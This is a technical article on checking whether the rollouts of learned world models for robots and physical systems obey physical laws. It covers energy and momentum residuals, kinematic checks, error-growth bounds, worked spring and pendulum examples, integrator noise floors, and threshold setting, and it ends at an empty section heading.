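# Physical-plausibility checks on the rollouts of learned world models

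## World models, rollouts and the physical laws they are not required to obey

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. Engineers use world models as substitutes for the real environment, so a robot can try thousands of movements without wear, injury or delay. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea from Craik through Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of the early 1990s to present-day video generators.

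The real environment obeys physical laws, so energy does not come from nowhere and a cup does not sink through a table. A world model learns from examples, and its ordinary training does not explicitly require its predictions to obey these laws. A physical-plausibility check computes how far a predicted trajectory breaks a known law (the physical residual), or whether it violates a constraint such as the solidity of objects, and compares the result with a threshold. The checks matter most when someone optimizes behavior against the predictions, because optimization can favor behavior that looks good only due to the model's errors.

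### Three kinds of world model

The most direct kind of world model predicts named physical quantities. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built one for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, lists the 45 numbers in its state: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. The model reads the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, at 50 steps per second. The model in *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) is similar, but its state includes the body's position and orientation, and the ground comes from a map made before training.

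Latent models start from richer observations, usually camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a vector called the latent state, and the model predicts how that vector changes. The best-known example is the Dreamer family of agents, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues. The vector's coordinates need not correspond to physical quantities such as height or speed, and the encoder may drop details that are small in the image but strongly affect the motion. The Shanghai team gives the examples of contact between a gripper and an object, and thin obstacles. Some latent models never reconstruct an image, so there is no picture to inspect.

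Action-conditioned video generators predict the frames themselves. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats such a model as a probability distribution over a fixed number of future frames, given what the robot sees now, its planned actions and an instruction. A current example is Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which generates photorealistic scenes that a user can explore in real time. Another is NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, for which the company published open models for interactive simulation in November 2026 (Joshi, 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*).

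The boundaries between types of world model are loose. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which predicts in a latent space but uses the methods of video generation and can decode every step into a frame. For checking, the important difference between models is how much work it takes to get positions, velocities and masses from their output.

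### From one prediction to a rollout

Write $f$ for the model, $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. A single prediction is $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A rollout repeats the operation on the model's own output:

$$\hat{s}_{t+k} = f(\hat{s}_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, H, \qquad \hat{s}_t = s_t .$$

Only the starting point comes from the world. $H$ is the horizon.

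A planner uses rollouts when choosing each action. One common approach is model-predictive control with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random action sequences, rolls each one out, scores the imagined results, and draws a new batch that resembles the best-scoring few. After some rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence found, observes what happened, and plans again. Replanning often from real observations limits how far the plan can drift.

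The alternative is to train a policy, a function that maps what the robot observes to an action, on imagined experience. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, a reward function scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. For each policy update, Robotic World Model generates 100 steps, or two seconds, in 4,096 parallel copies, which makes 409,600 predicted states that nobody inspects. Dreamer 4 learned in this way to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It trained on recorded play and imagined rollouts, without interacting with the game.

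### What the training loss contains

The simplest training loss is the squared error of one prediction, averaged over recorded transitions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \right\|^2 .$$

Latent models often use the same formula with latent vectors in place of states. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) does this and adds a term that keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. Li and colleagues sum the error over eight successive steps of the model's own rollout and include the error on extra signals such as foot contacts.

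Video models mostly learn by removing noise. In the version that Hafner and colleagues build on, one takes a clean data point $x_1$ and pure noise $x_0$, mixes them as $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau x_1$ with a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the direction from noise to data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| f(x_\tau, \tau) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2 .$$

The network generates a frame by starting from noise and following its predicted directions in small steps. A world model also takes the past frames and the actions as input.

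Every symbol in these formulas stands for data, noise, an action or a prediction, and none represents a mass, an energy function or the shape of an object. The recorded data obey the laws of physics, so a model that fitted the true dynamics perfectly would too. A real model has some error, and the loss measures only its size, not whether it breaks a physical law.

A mass on a frictionless spring has energy $\tfrac{1}{2}(q^2 + p^2)$ in suitable units, where $q$ is the displacement and $p$ the momentum. Its true motion follows a circle in the plane of $q$ and $p$, which is a level set, the set of all states with the same energy. Suppose model A lands 0.1% too far from the center at every step, while model B lands on the circle but 0.001 radians too far along it. On a circle of radius 1, both models miss by 0.001 per step, so they have the same loss. After a rollout of 100 steps, both are about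 0.1 away from the true state, but model A has gained 22% in energy and model B has gained none. An energy check would therefore catch model A and pass model B, even though model B is almost equally wrong.

A second gap can remain even when the loss falls. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physically Viable World Models* that different physical systems can produce the same observations. In one of their simulated scenes, a ball rolls down a ramp into a small tower whose shape stays the same while its material changes, for example from wood to steel. How the tower collapses depends on the density of the blocks. A model that has only the shape to go on can only guess, and more video of undisturbed towers would not help. Thorpe and colleagues accept that full access to the state, varied interventions or strong physical assumptions may make the dynamics learnable, but they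 argue that current training usually lacks these.

It is possible to add the missing terms. The Shanghai team gives a general form, which in simpler symbols reads

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{\text{prediction}} + w_1 R_{\text{motion}} + w_2 R_{\text{conservation}} + w_3 R_{\text{contact}},$$

in which the last three terms penalize violations of the equations of motion, of conservation laws, and of boundary or contact conditions. Ordinary training amounts to setting all three weights to zero. Even with positive weights the laws are, in the team's words, "encouraged rather than guaranteed", since a better fit to the data can outweigh the penalty. Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks go further and derive the motion from a learned energy function or Lagrangian. Li and colleagues left such structure out on purpose. It takes expert knowledge of each robot and task, they argue, and a model without it carries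 over more easily to new ones.

### How small errors grow

Training on single steps gives the model true states as input, whereas a rollout gives it predictions. Two things then add up: the fresh error of each step, and whatever the model makes of the errors already present. A proposition in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) puts this as a recursion. If $e_k$ is the error after $k$ steps and $\varepsilon_k$ the error the model would make at step $k$ from a true state, then

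$$e_k \le L\, e_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two states. With the same $\varepsilon$ at every step, $L = 0.9$ keeps the total below $10\varepsilon$ forever. $L = 1$ allows $100\varepsilon$ after 100 steps. $L = 1.1$ allows about $138{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which is a ceiling and not a forecast, but it shows why a small one-step error promises little about a long rollout.

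Singh measured the effect by training the Robotic World Model network in two ways on the same recordings. One set of models always received the true previous states (teacher forcing), while the other learned from its own eight-step rollouts. The teacher-forced models were about 10% better at predicting one step ahead, but their error was twice that of the other models at 100 steps and five times as large at 368 steps. Over two seconds, their predicted joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the other models. The data cover a single simulated robot trotting on flat ground, but the reversal also appeared in two of the three other network types Singh tried.

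Singh found the cause by starting two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, giving them the same commands, and tracking the gap between them. In models trained one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second. It shrank at 0.43 per second in models trained on eight of their own steps, and at 1.38 per second in those trained on 32. Models whose gap doesn't grow can still forecast badly. Of 17 models that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had a gap that shrank or held steady. A shrinking gap can also conflict with physical laws. A model of a frictionless pendulum that shrank every such gap would make swings of different energy converge, so it could not conserve energy.

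In their video model, Hafner and colleagues have the network predict the clean representation, because predicting the direction toward it produced subtle errors that accumulated from frame to frame. They also add slight noise to the past frames so that the model is less sensitive to errors in the frames it generates. Both measures make rollouts more stable, but neither includes a physical law.

### What a check can compute

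Mechanics supplies a fair number of quantities to test, and they differ a good deal in what one has to know beforehand.

| Quantity | What should hold | What one must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Kinetic plus potential energy keeps its value if nothing does work on the system and nothing dissipates energy | Masses, moments of inertia, positions, velocities, and the potential (gravity, spring stiffness) |
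| Momentum | $\sum m_i v_i$ keeps its value if the outside forces cancel | Masses, velocities, and which outside forces act |
| Angular momentum | $\sum (r_i \times m_i v_i + I_i \omega_i)$ keeps its value if the outside torques about the chosen point cancel | The same, plus positions, rotation rates and moments of inertia |
| Mass | The amount of matter in a closed region keeps its value | Volumes and densities, or a count of particles, and what crosses the boundary |
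| Energy balance | $E_{t+1} - E_t = W_t - D_t$ (work done on the system minus energy dissipated) | Everything needed for energy, plus motor torques, outside forces and a model of friction |
| Kinematic identity | Position changes at the rate that the velocity gives | Positions, velocities and the length of a time step |
| Non-penetration | The gap between two solid objects is never negative | Shapes, positions and orientations |
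| Object permanence | An object continues to exist while out of view | Which object is which across frames, and whether it could have left the scene |
| Joint limits | Each joint angle stays within its range | Joint angles and the robot's specifications |

Energy, momentum, angular momentum and mass are conserved under the conditions given, but much of what robots do falls outside those conditions. A walking robot's momentum changes constantly because it pushes against the ground, and its motors add energy. The energy balance can still be checked. The work the motors do over one time step, $W_t$, is roughly $\sum_j \tau_j \dot{q}_j \Delta t$, which is torque times joint speed times the length of the time step, summed over the joints. Friction is harder to estimate because it depends on surfaces and loads that nobody may have measured. But dissipation cannot be negative, so a one-sided test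 needs no friction model. It checks that the energy rises by no more than the work done, $E_{t+1} - E_t \le W_t$. This detects a robot that gains energy from nothing, but not one that loses energy too fast.

Even a state model may not include every quantity needed for an energy check. The 45-number state in *Robotic World Model* includes the torques and joint speeds needed to calculate motor work, but not the masses or the height of the body. The masses have to come from the robot's design files. Calculating gravitational energy requires reconstructing changes in height by adding up the vertical velocity over time, which introduces its own error. The state in *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* includes the height but not the torques, which would have to be calculated from the joint targets and the motor controller's settings.

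Kinematic identities need the least information to check because they involve no masses or forces. They hold only approximately at a finite time step, because the velocity changes between samples. Singh therefore divides the mismatch between predicted joint angles and predicted joint speeds by the same mismatch in the recorded data, so a value of 1 means the prediction is as consistent as the recording. Some relations are exact, such as the unit length of the vector that gives the direction of gravity.

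A related measure, from *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026), compares each predicted state with a simple extrapolation of the previous one, for instance at constant velocity. Real bodies accelerate, so true motion scores above zero, while a model that lets everything coast forever scores exactly zero. Schäfer and colleagues stress that a low score is therefore not evidence of correct physics.

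Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, regard violations in the physical domain, such as objects passing through each other, as immediately detectable because exact reference solutions exist. This is reasonable for a simulated scene with known parameters. A latent model's vectors must first be decoded into physical quantities, and the decoder makes errors too. Alternatively, one can search the latent space for a quantity that behaves like an invariant. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports one that stays nearly constant while the model receives observations and drifts once the model runs on its own predictions. For video, software has to track objects through the frames, and somebody has to supply the frame rate and the scale of the scene. Masses are not visible, which rules out most energy and momentum checks unless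 the masses are known or cancel out of the equations, as they do in free fall.

Ensemble disagreement needs none of this knowledge. One trains several models separately on the same task, gives them the same input, and measures the spread of their predictions, for example as the standard deviation. The models should agree where training data are plentiful and differ where they are sparse, so the spread estimates the uncertainty due to lack of data. Designers often save computation by letting the models share most of their network. The five models in the released version of Robotic World Model share 89% of their parameters, which limits how far they can disagree. The spread also doesn't test predictions against physical laws, so it misses any error that all the models share, such as adding the same spurious energy to a pendulum.

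## What a violated or satisfied law proves about a rollout

### From a residual to a lower bound on the error

Let $I$ be an invariant of the real system, for example the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Its residual after $k$ steps is the change since the start of the rollout:

$$r_k = I(\hat{s}_{t+k}) - I(s_t) .$$

In the real system $I$ keeps its value, so $I(s_t) = I(s_{t+k})$. The residual therefore equals the difference in $I$ between the predicted state and the true state at the same moment, even though nobody has observed that true state. Suppose that $I$ changes by at most $L_I$ per unit of distance in the region that contains both states. ($L_I$ is the Lipschitz constant of the invariant, whereas the $L$ of the error recursion belonged to the model.) Then $|r_k| \le L_I \|\hat{s}_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\|$, and dividing by $L_I$ gives

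$$\|\hat{s}_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\| \ge \frac{|r_k|}{L_I} .$$

For a smooth invariant on a convex region, $L_I$ is the maximum length of its gradient there. The true state stays on the level set where the rollout began, so the error is at least the distance from the predicted state to that set.

The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. The residual is zero everywhere on the correct level set, so if that set is a circle of radius 1, the error can still be as large as 2. Some level sets are unbounded. The kinetic energy of a puck on frictionless ice is the same at every position, so passing an energy check puts no limit on the error in the puck's position.

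Constraints work the same way. If two predicted balls overlap by 2 cm, at least one of them is 1 cm or more from its true position, because real balls do not overlap. If the predicted balls don't overlap, their positions could still be wrong by any distance the room allows.

A large energy residual also proves that the model's predicted rate of change of the state was badly wrong somewhere along the rollout. This follows from a bound that Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. If the error in the predicted rate of change is less than $\delta$ everywhere in a bounded region, the energy residual after time $T$ is less than $T\delta$ times the greatest length of the energy's gradient in that region.

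The same result implies that the energy residual can stay small while the state error becomes large. The residual grows at most in proportion to time, but the state error in a chaotic system can grow exponentially. If small differences grow by a factor of $e$ every second, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in about seven seconds. Over the same period, the energy residual of a model with $\delta = 0.001$ and an energy gradient of norm at most 1 is no more than 0.007.

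### Wrong models of a spring

Take the mass on a spring again, with unit mass and unit stiffness. If it starts at $x = 1$ with velocity $v = 0$, its energy $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + v^2)$ is 0.5 and its true motion is $x = \cos t$, $v = -\sin t$.

One model, Fast, predicts $x = \cos(1.05t)$ and $v = -\sin(1.05t)$. Its energy is exactly 0.5 at all times, so its energy residual is zero. At $t = 30$, however, it is 1.5 radians ahead of the true motion, which puts its state $2\sin(0.75) = 1.36$ from the true state.

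A second model, Growing, has the right phase but gains 1% energy per second. At $t = 30$ its energy is $0.5 \times 1.01^{30} = 0.674$, so the residual is 0.174. The amplitude has grown to 1.16, so the state error is 0.16. The magnitude of the energy gradient equals the state's distance from the center, which is at most 1.16 here, so the lower bound on the state error is $0.174 / 1.16 = 0.15$. This is close to the actual error because Growing's error is perpendicular to the level set, unlike Fast's, which runs along it.

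An engineer who ranked the two models by energy residual would choose Fast, even though its error is more than eight times Growing's. The ranking by error also changes over time. Fast's error peaks after 63 seconds, when it is on the opposite side of the circle from the true position. After 126 seconds it has gained a full turn and matches the truth again. Growing has the larger error from about 111 to 126 seconds. Calibrating residuals against measured errors may give a usable ranking for a particular model and task, but the bound alone doesn't.

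A kinematic check detects the error in Fast. The derivative of its predicted position is $-1.05\sin(1.05t)$, which is 5% larger in magnitude than its predicted velocity. The mismatch reaches 0.05 within 1.5 seconds, when the state error is only 0.07. But at $t = 30$ the predicted mass is almost at rest and the mismatch is just 0.004, so the check has to cover the whole rollout, not only its end.

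Two more models show what the kinematic check misses. Stiff predicts the same positions as Fast, with velocities that match them: $x = \cos(1.05t)$, $v = -1.05\sin(1.05t)$. This is how a mass moves on a spring that is 10% stiffer. Frozen predicts $x = 1$ and $v = 0$ forever, as if the stretched spring exerted no force. The table adds a force check, which compares the predicted acceleration with the true spring force, $-x$.

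| Model | Largest energy residual | Largest kinematic mismatch | Largest force mismatch | State error at $t = 30$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.36 |
| Growing | 0.174 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| Stiff | 0.051 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Frozen passes both the energy check and the kinematic check, although its error is about as large as Fast's. Stiff passes the kinematic check and conserves $\tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + 1.1025x^2)$ rather than the true energy. Similarly, a Hamiltonian neural network conserves the energy it has learned, which may differ from the true one. The force check is the only one that all four models fail, but the sizes of their mismatches do not rank them by error.

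### The same errors in computed orbits

Astronomers and physicists know Fast's kind of error well from their own simulations. An integrator is a numerical method that advances the equations of motion in small time steps. Symplectic integrators preserve the geometry of Hamiltonian mechanics, including areas in the plane of position and momentum, and their energy errors stay bounded for periodic motion. Scuro and Chin's *Forward Symplectic Integrators and the Long Time Phase Error in Periodic Motions* describes what happens when such a method computes a planet's elliptical orbit. The ellipse keeps its size, which shows excellent energy conservation, but it slowly turns, so the planet ends up in the wrong place. This phase error grows in proportion to the number of orbits. For small time steps $\Delta t$, the energy error left after one full period is smaller than the phase error by a factor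 of order $(\Delta t)^2$. A smaller step reduces both errors but reduces the energy error faster, so energy conservation increasingly overstates the accuracy of the simulation.

Checking another invariant, the direction of the orbit's long axis, would catch the turning ellipse, because this direction stays fixed in the true orbit (physicists express this with the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector). The check would still miss a planet that is on the right ellipse but ahead of its true position.

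*A novel energy-conserving scheme for eight-dimensional systems* (2019) compares a method built to conserve energy with other integrators, including a Runge–Kutta method, a general-purpose type that does not conserve energy exactly. The new method conserved energy best, but with small time steps and short runs its positions were no more accurate than those of Runge–Kutta. After a long enough time on eccentric orbits, Runge–Kutta had larger position errors. The paper's explanation is that errors kept out of the energy go into the position, mostly as mismatches of frequency and phase. For bounded motion, it regards such errors as typically ignorable because they leave the orbit's shape intact. That seems right for studying the orbit's shape, but it would be wrong for a robot that has to catch a swinging object and needs to know where the object is at a given moment.

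### How many checks would be enough

The state of a system with $n$ coordinates consists of $n$ positions and $n$ velocities. The kinematic checks determine how the positions change. Energy conservation adds one equation, which leaves $n - 1$ of the accelerations undetermined. For the mass on a spring, $n - 1$ is zero, so the two checks together imply the right force whenever the mass is moving. Frozen passes both checks because it never moves. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has 18 coordinates, including six for the position and orientation of its body, so 17 directions of acceleration remain undetermined even if the energy and kinematic checks are perfect.

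An energy check cannot detect a spurious force at right angles to the motion, because such a force does no work. For example, a model could predict that a puck on frictionless ice travels in circles at constant speed. The puck's energy would be constant and its velocity would match its change of position, but its momentum would keep changing direction, so a momentum check would detect the error.

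A rollout that starts from the true state and satisfies the complete equation of motion at every moment is the true trajectory, at least for smooth deterministic motion. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind in a simulated arena with two moving disks. The check runs the exact simulator for one step from each predicted state and action, then compares the result with the model's next prediction. Four other tests look for overlap between the disks, positions beyond the walls, displacements too large for the predicted speeds, and mismatches between the recorded and intended changes to the scene. The score is the maximum of the five, so a good result on one test can't offset a bad result on another.

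The replay, however, requires the exact simulator. Anyone who has one for the real task has less need for a learned model, except for speed. The simpler checks are useful because they require less knowledge, but for the same reason they leave some errors undetected.

Checking rollouts against even a complete set of conservation laws and constraints does not test whether a model responds correctly to actions. Chu and colleagues treat consistency with constraints and sensitivity to interventions as separate requirements, neither of which implies the other. For example, a model of a motorized pendulum might predict free swinging whatever the motor does. Each rollout would be physically correct for a free pendulum, so a check would catch the error only if it included the work done by the motor.

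### Driven and damped systems

Friction and motors usually leave no invariant to test. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* gives the argument for damping: if every trajectory converges to the same resting state, any continuous quantity that stays constant along all of them must have the same value everywhere. The energy balance takes the invariant's place. Its residual for one step is

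$$\rho_t = E(\hat{s}_{t+1}) - E(\hat{s}_t) - W_t + D_t ,$$

with $W_t$ the work done and $D_t$ the energy dissipated, as before. For the pendulum model that does not respond to its motor, $\rho_t = -W_t$ if friction is absent, so the error shows up as soon as the motor does any work.

This residual proves something different from the invariant residual. Let $s^*$ be the state that the real system would reach in one step from $\hat{s}_t$ under the same action. If $W_t$ and $D_t$ are correct for that step, then $E(s^*) = E(\hat{s}_t) + W_t - D_t$, and so

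$$\|\hat{s}_{t+1} - s^*\| \ge \frac{|\rho_t|}{L_E} ,$$

where $L_E$ is the Lipschitz constant of the energy. The bound concerns the fresh error of one step. It does not measure the distance from the true trajectory, because the work depends on the path. If a model predicts that a joint turns twice as fast as it really does under a given torque, the calculated work doubles as well. The energy balance along the rollout can then hold perfectly while the joint's position is far off.

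When friction is unknown, one can still use the one-sided test, $E(\hat{s}_{t+1}) - E(\hat{s}_t) \le W_t$, but many wrong predictions pass it. Suppose a friction force of $-0.1v$ also acts on the mass on the spring. After 30 seconds the real motion has lost 95% of its energy, while a model that left friction out would still predict an amplitude of 1. Its state error is 0.78, but it passes the test at every step because its energy never rises.

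Applying the inequality to each step is better than applying it to the whole rollout. The summed version only requires that the final energy not exceed the initial energy plus the total work. A ball that loses half its energy in a bounce and regains it in midair without any source would satisfy the summed version but fail the per-step version at the step where its energy rises.

Errors can also cancel across space. *Cosmic Texture from a Broken Global SU(3) Symmetry* simulates a field on a grid and compares energy conservation at each grid point with conservation of the total. Local violations averaged about 2% per point for smooth fields, but on large grids the total looked "ridiculously good" because many small errors averaged away. In a rollout with several objects, an energy error in one can cancel an error in another. Testing each object separately avoids this, but requires knowing the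 forces between them.

### Unknown masses, friction and contact

Every energy or momentum check relies on numbers that someone has to supply, and if these are wrong, a correct rollout can fail. A violation therefore proves only that either the model or the checker's description of the system is wrong.

If the unknown quantities have known ranges, the energy balance still gives an interval. If dissipation lies between $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$, the energy change must lie between $W_t - D_{\max}$ and $W_t - D_{\min}$. A mass known to within 10% makes the kinetic energy uncertain by 10% too. At constant speed, this error cancels in the difference. But when a cart speeds up from 1 to 3 meters per second, its calculated gain in kinetic energy is also uncertain by 10%.

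If the masses are unknown, a single event may prove nothing. In a head-on collision between two objects, momentum conservation requires $m_1 \Delta v_1 = -m_2 \Delta v_2$. As long as the velocities change in opposite directions, some ratio of masses satisfies the equation. But a second collision between the same two objects provides a test, because it must give the same ratio.

*IMPLY* (2026) turns this idea into a score for models that predict what happens when a robot pushes an object. It takes several rollouts, uses a simulator to find the one object whose physical properties best explain all of them, and scores what remains unexplained. This doesn't require knowing the object's true properties. But a model whose predictions don't depend on the object also implies the same object every time, and self-consistency alone scored such a model exactly as well as the truth. Adding two observed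 pushes of the real object was enough to expose it. Similarly, a checker that estimated the spring's stiffness from Stiff's rollout would get 1.1025 and find no fault, while one real oscillation would reveal the discrepancy.

Contact is harder because large forces act for a very short time. A momentum balance over one step reads

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = F_t\,\Delta t + J_t ,$$

with $F_t$ the known forces and $J_t$ the impulse from contact. If $J_t$ can take any value, it absorbs any error and the equation tests nothing. Some restrictions remain. The impulse must be zero when nothing touches, ordinary dry surfaces push and do not pull, and friction cannot exceed a certain fraction of the pressing force. A prediction in which a falling cup changes direction in mid-air still fails, whereas one in which it bounces off the table somewhat too hard may not.

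A momentum balance that leaves out contact produces a misleading residual. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained a network to predict a ball bouncing inside a cube and measured the change in its momentum since the start. This residual picked out the worst predictions no better than chance. Their explanation is that each wall reverses one component of the momentum, so the residual reflects bounces instead of errors. Gravity must also contribute, because it changes the ball's vertical velocity by about 0.1 meters per second in each hundredth of a second, even between bounces. We can therefore learn little from this failure about a proper momentum balance, which would subtract gravity and allow an impulse at the walls.

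The energy residual did better in the same experiment, even though the bounces dissipate energy. The ball kept 70% to 95% of its speed perpendicular to the wall, depending on the trajectory, so a dropped ball would return to 49% to 90% of the height it fell from. A checker who doesn't know the figure for a given trajectory can rule out a rebound above 90%, but has to accept a prediction of 85% for a ball that returns to 50%.

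Engineers use the same balances on real robots to detect collisions. They trust the equations, so they treat a residual as a sign of an outside force that the equations leave out. The energy balance misses a push on a robot that is standing still, or a push at right angles to the motion, because neither does any work. A momentum balance for each joint can detect such pushes.

### Noise floors and thresholds

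A check needs a threshold because true trajectories do not give a residual of exactly zero. Most true trajectories in this field come from simulators, and a simulator's integrator introduces energy errors of its own. If the invariant varies by up to $\eta$ along a true trajectory, and calculating it from the predicted state adds an error of up to $\zeta$, the bound becomes

$$\|\hat{s}_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\| \ge \frac{|r_k| - \eta - \zeta}{L_I} .$$

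A residual below $\eta + \zeta$ proves nothing, which makes this sum the natural lowest value for the threshold.

The pendulum in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, is a good example. Moens, in *Pendulum*, sets out the update rule in a tutorial version modeled on it. With the standard settings and no motor torque, it is

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \dot\theta_t + 15 \sin\theta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \dot\theta_{t+1}\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta t = 0.05 ,$$

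where $\theta$ is the angle from upright. The position update uses the new velocity, and this makes the method symplectic. The textbook energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{6}\dot\theta^2 + 5\cos\theta$, but the simulated pendulum does not keep it constant. It very nearly conserves a neighboring quantity instead, which numerical analysts call a shadow Hamiltonian or shadow energy.

The spring shows how this works with an exact formula. *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017) analyzes a symplectic method that updates position first and then momentum. For a time step $\tau$, it exactly conserves

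$$\tilde{H} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^2 + q^2) + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,pq .$$

The simulated state moves around a slightly flattened ellipse instead of a circle. The textbook energy $\tfrac{1}{2}(p^2 + q^2)$ therefore rises and falls during each cycle, with no lasting gain or loss. For $\tau = 0.05$, its highest and lowest values differ by about 5%. When velocity is updated first, as in Gymnasium, the extra term changes sign.

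Scuro and Chin give a general formula for the corresponding term in other systems. For the Gymnasium pendulum, with the sign changed for the order of the updates, it gives a shadow energy of about $E + 0.125\,\dot\theta\sin\theta$. If the pendulum starts at rest in a horizontal position, $E$ falls by about 0.42 on the way down and rises to 0.42 above its initial value on the way up. Each of these swings is about 8% of the kinetic energy at the bottom, which is about 5. *Correcting a learned physical invariant* found that the textbook energy oscillated by about 12% on its own set of true pendulum trajectories, with no long-term drift, and treated this as the noise floor.

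A 12% threshold is rather coarse. Growing, which gains 1% per second, would take more than 11 seconds to cross it. A more sensitive check is to test the shadow energy, which for the horizontal release varies by only about 0.02, compared with 0.85 for the textbook energy, but this requires knowing the integrator and its time step. Another is to look for a trend in the energy. According to *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021), the energy error of a symplectic method of order $p$ and step $h$ stays within a band of width proportional to $h^p$ for exponentially long times, provided the motion stays in a bounded region, whereas with other methods it typically grows like $t\,h^p$. Averaging the energy over whole cycles removes most of the oscillation and leaves the drift.

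People who simulate molecules read their energy curves this way. *Path Integral Methods in Atomistic Modelling* (2026) recommends energy conservation as a monitor of accuracy and treats systematic drift as a sign of a very substantial violation, which simulations should avoid. It also states the assumption behind the practice, that a run with poor energy conservation will have sizable errors in other quantities too. Fast refutes the reverse assumption, that good conservation means small errors.

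Drift is evidence against a world model only if the simulator that generated its training data has none. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, updates position and velocity from the old values of both. On the unit spring it multiplies the energy by $1 + \tau^2$ at every step, which for $\tau = 0.05$ is a gain of 5% per second. A model that reproduced this simulator perfectly would gain energy five times as fast as Growing. It would rightly fail the check as a description of a real spring, but its predictions would match its data exactly.

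Simulators also contain rules that are not physical laws. Gymnasium's pendulum has a speed limit of 8 radians per second, and cutting the speed to that limit removes energy. By the textbook formula, a pendulum that passes through the upright position at more than 2 radians per second will hit the limit near the bottom. *Correcting a learned physical invariant* discarded all such trajectories for this reason.

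The checker's own arithmetic adds to the floor. If the rollout has 50 steps per second and the checker compares the change in the spring's position with the velocity at the start of each step, even the true motion shows a mismatch of up to 0.01, more than Growing's 0.006. Averaging the velocities at the start and end of each step reduces this to about 0.00003. Decoding errors in a latent model are usually much larger and have no such simple fix.

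One can set the threshold by adding a margin to the largest residual found on many true trajectories. This keeps false alarms rare for motions like those in the sample, but it misses small violations. Tolerances can also be graded, as in *Nbody2*, a code that follows many bodies under their mutual gravity. The code first adjusts the total energy for collisions, escaping bodies and outside forces. If the remaining energy error is above the tolerance, the code tightens its accuracy settings for the steps ahead. If the error is more than five times the tolerance, the code can return to the last saved state and recompute the interval with smaller steps. Smaller steps help because the code has the right equations and only approximates their solution. Rerunning a learned model from the same state, with the same actions and random numbers, reproduces the error.

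## Controlled experiments on systems whose invariants are known

For a pendulum, a mass on a spring or a thrown ball, one can calculate the true trajectory and the system's energy. Experiments on such systems can compare energy residuals with state errors and test whether a method for detecting invariants in data identifies the right one.

### Accurate rollouts whose energy varies

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on three simulated systems. A diffusion model is a network that generates its output by removing noise. Theirs generates the change over the next 0.005 seconds from the current state. A 200-step rollout lasts one second, about half a period of their pendulum or spring. They measured how much the energy varies within each trajectory.

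| System | Mean squared rollout error | Standard deviation of energy, true | Standard deviation of energy, rollout | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios are so large mainly because the true variation is almost zero. The projectile and spring data come from exact formulas, so their energy varies only through rounding. More precise arithmetic would make the ratios larger without any change in the model. For the pendulum, the starting energies range from about −9.8 to 4.5, and 0.023 is 0.2% of that range.

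This variation is also unsurprising for a model of this accuracy. If the pendulum's rollout error is in physical units, each coordinate is typically off by about 0.02. The energy gradient reaches about 10, so an error of that size could change the energy by up to 0.2. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that accuracy and conservation are separate qualities of a model. The wrong spring models in the previous section support that in principle, but these rollouts are fairly accurate and also conserve energy fairly well. A standard deviation also doesn't distinguish steady drift from harmless fluctuation, and one second is a short time for drift to build up.

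Longer rollouts can reveal energy drift that shorter ones miss. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) includes a model trained with a heavy penalty on changes in the true energy. At first its energy drifted far less than that of a network with built-in energy conservation, but by 2,000 steps the drift had grown without bound.

### Learning an invariant from trajectories

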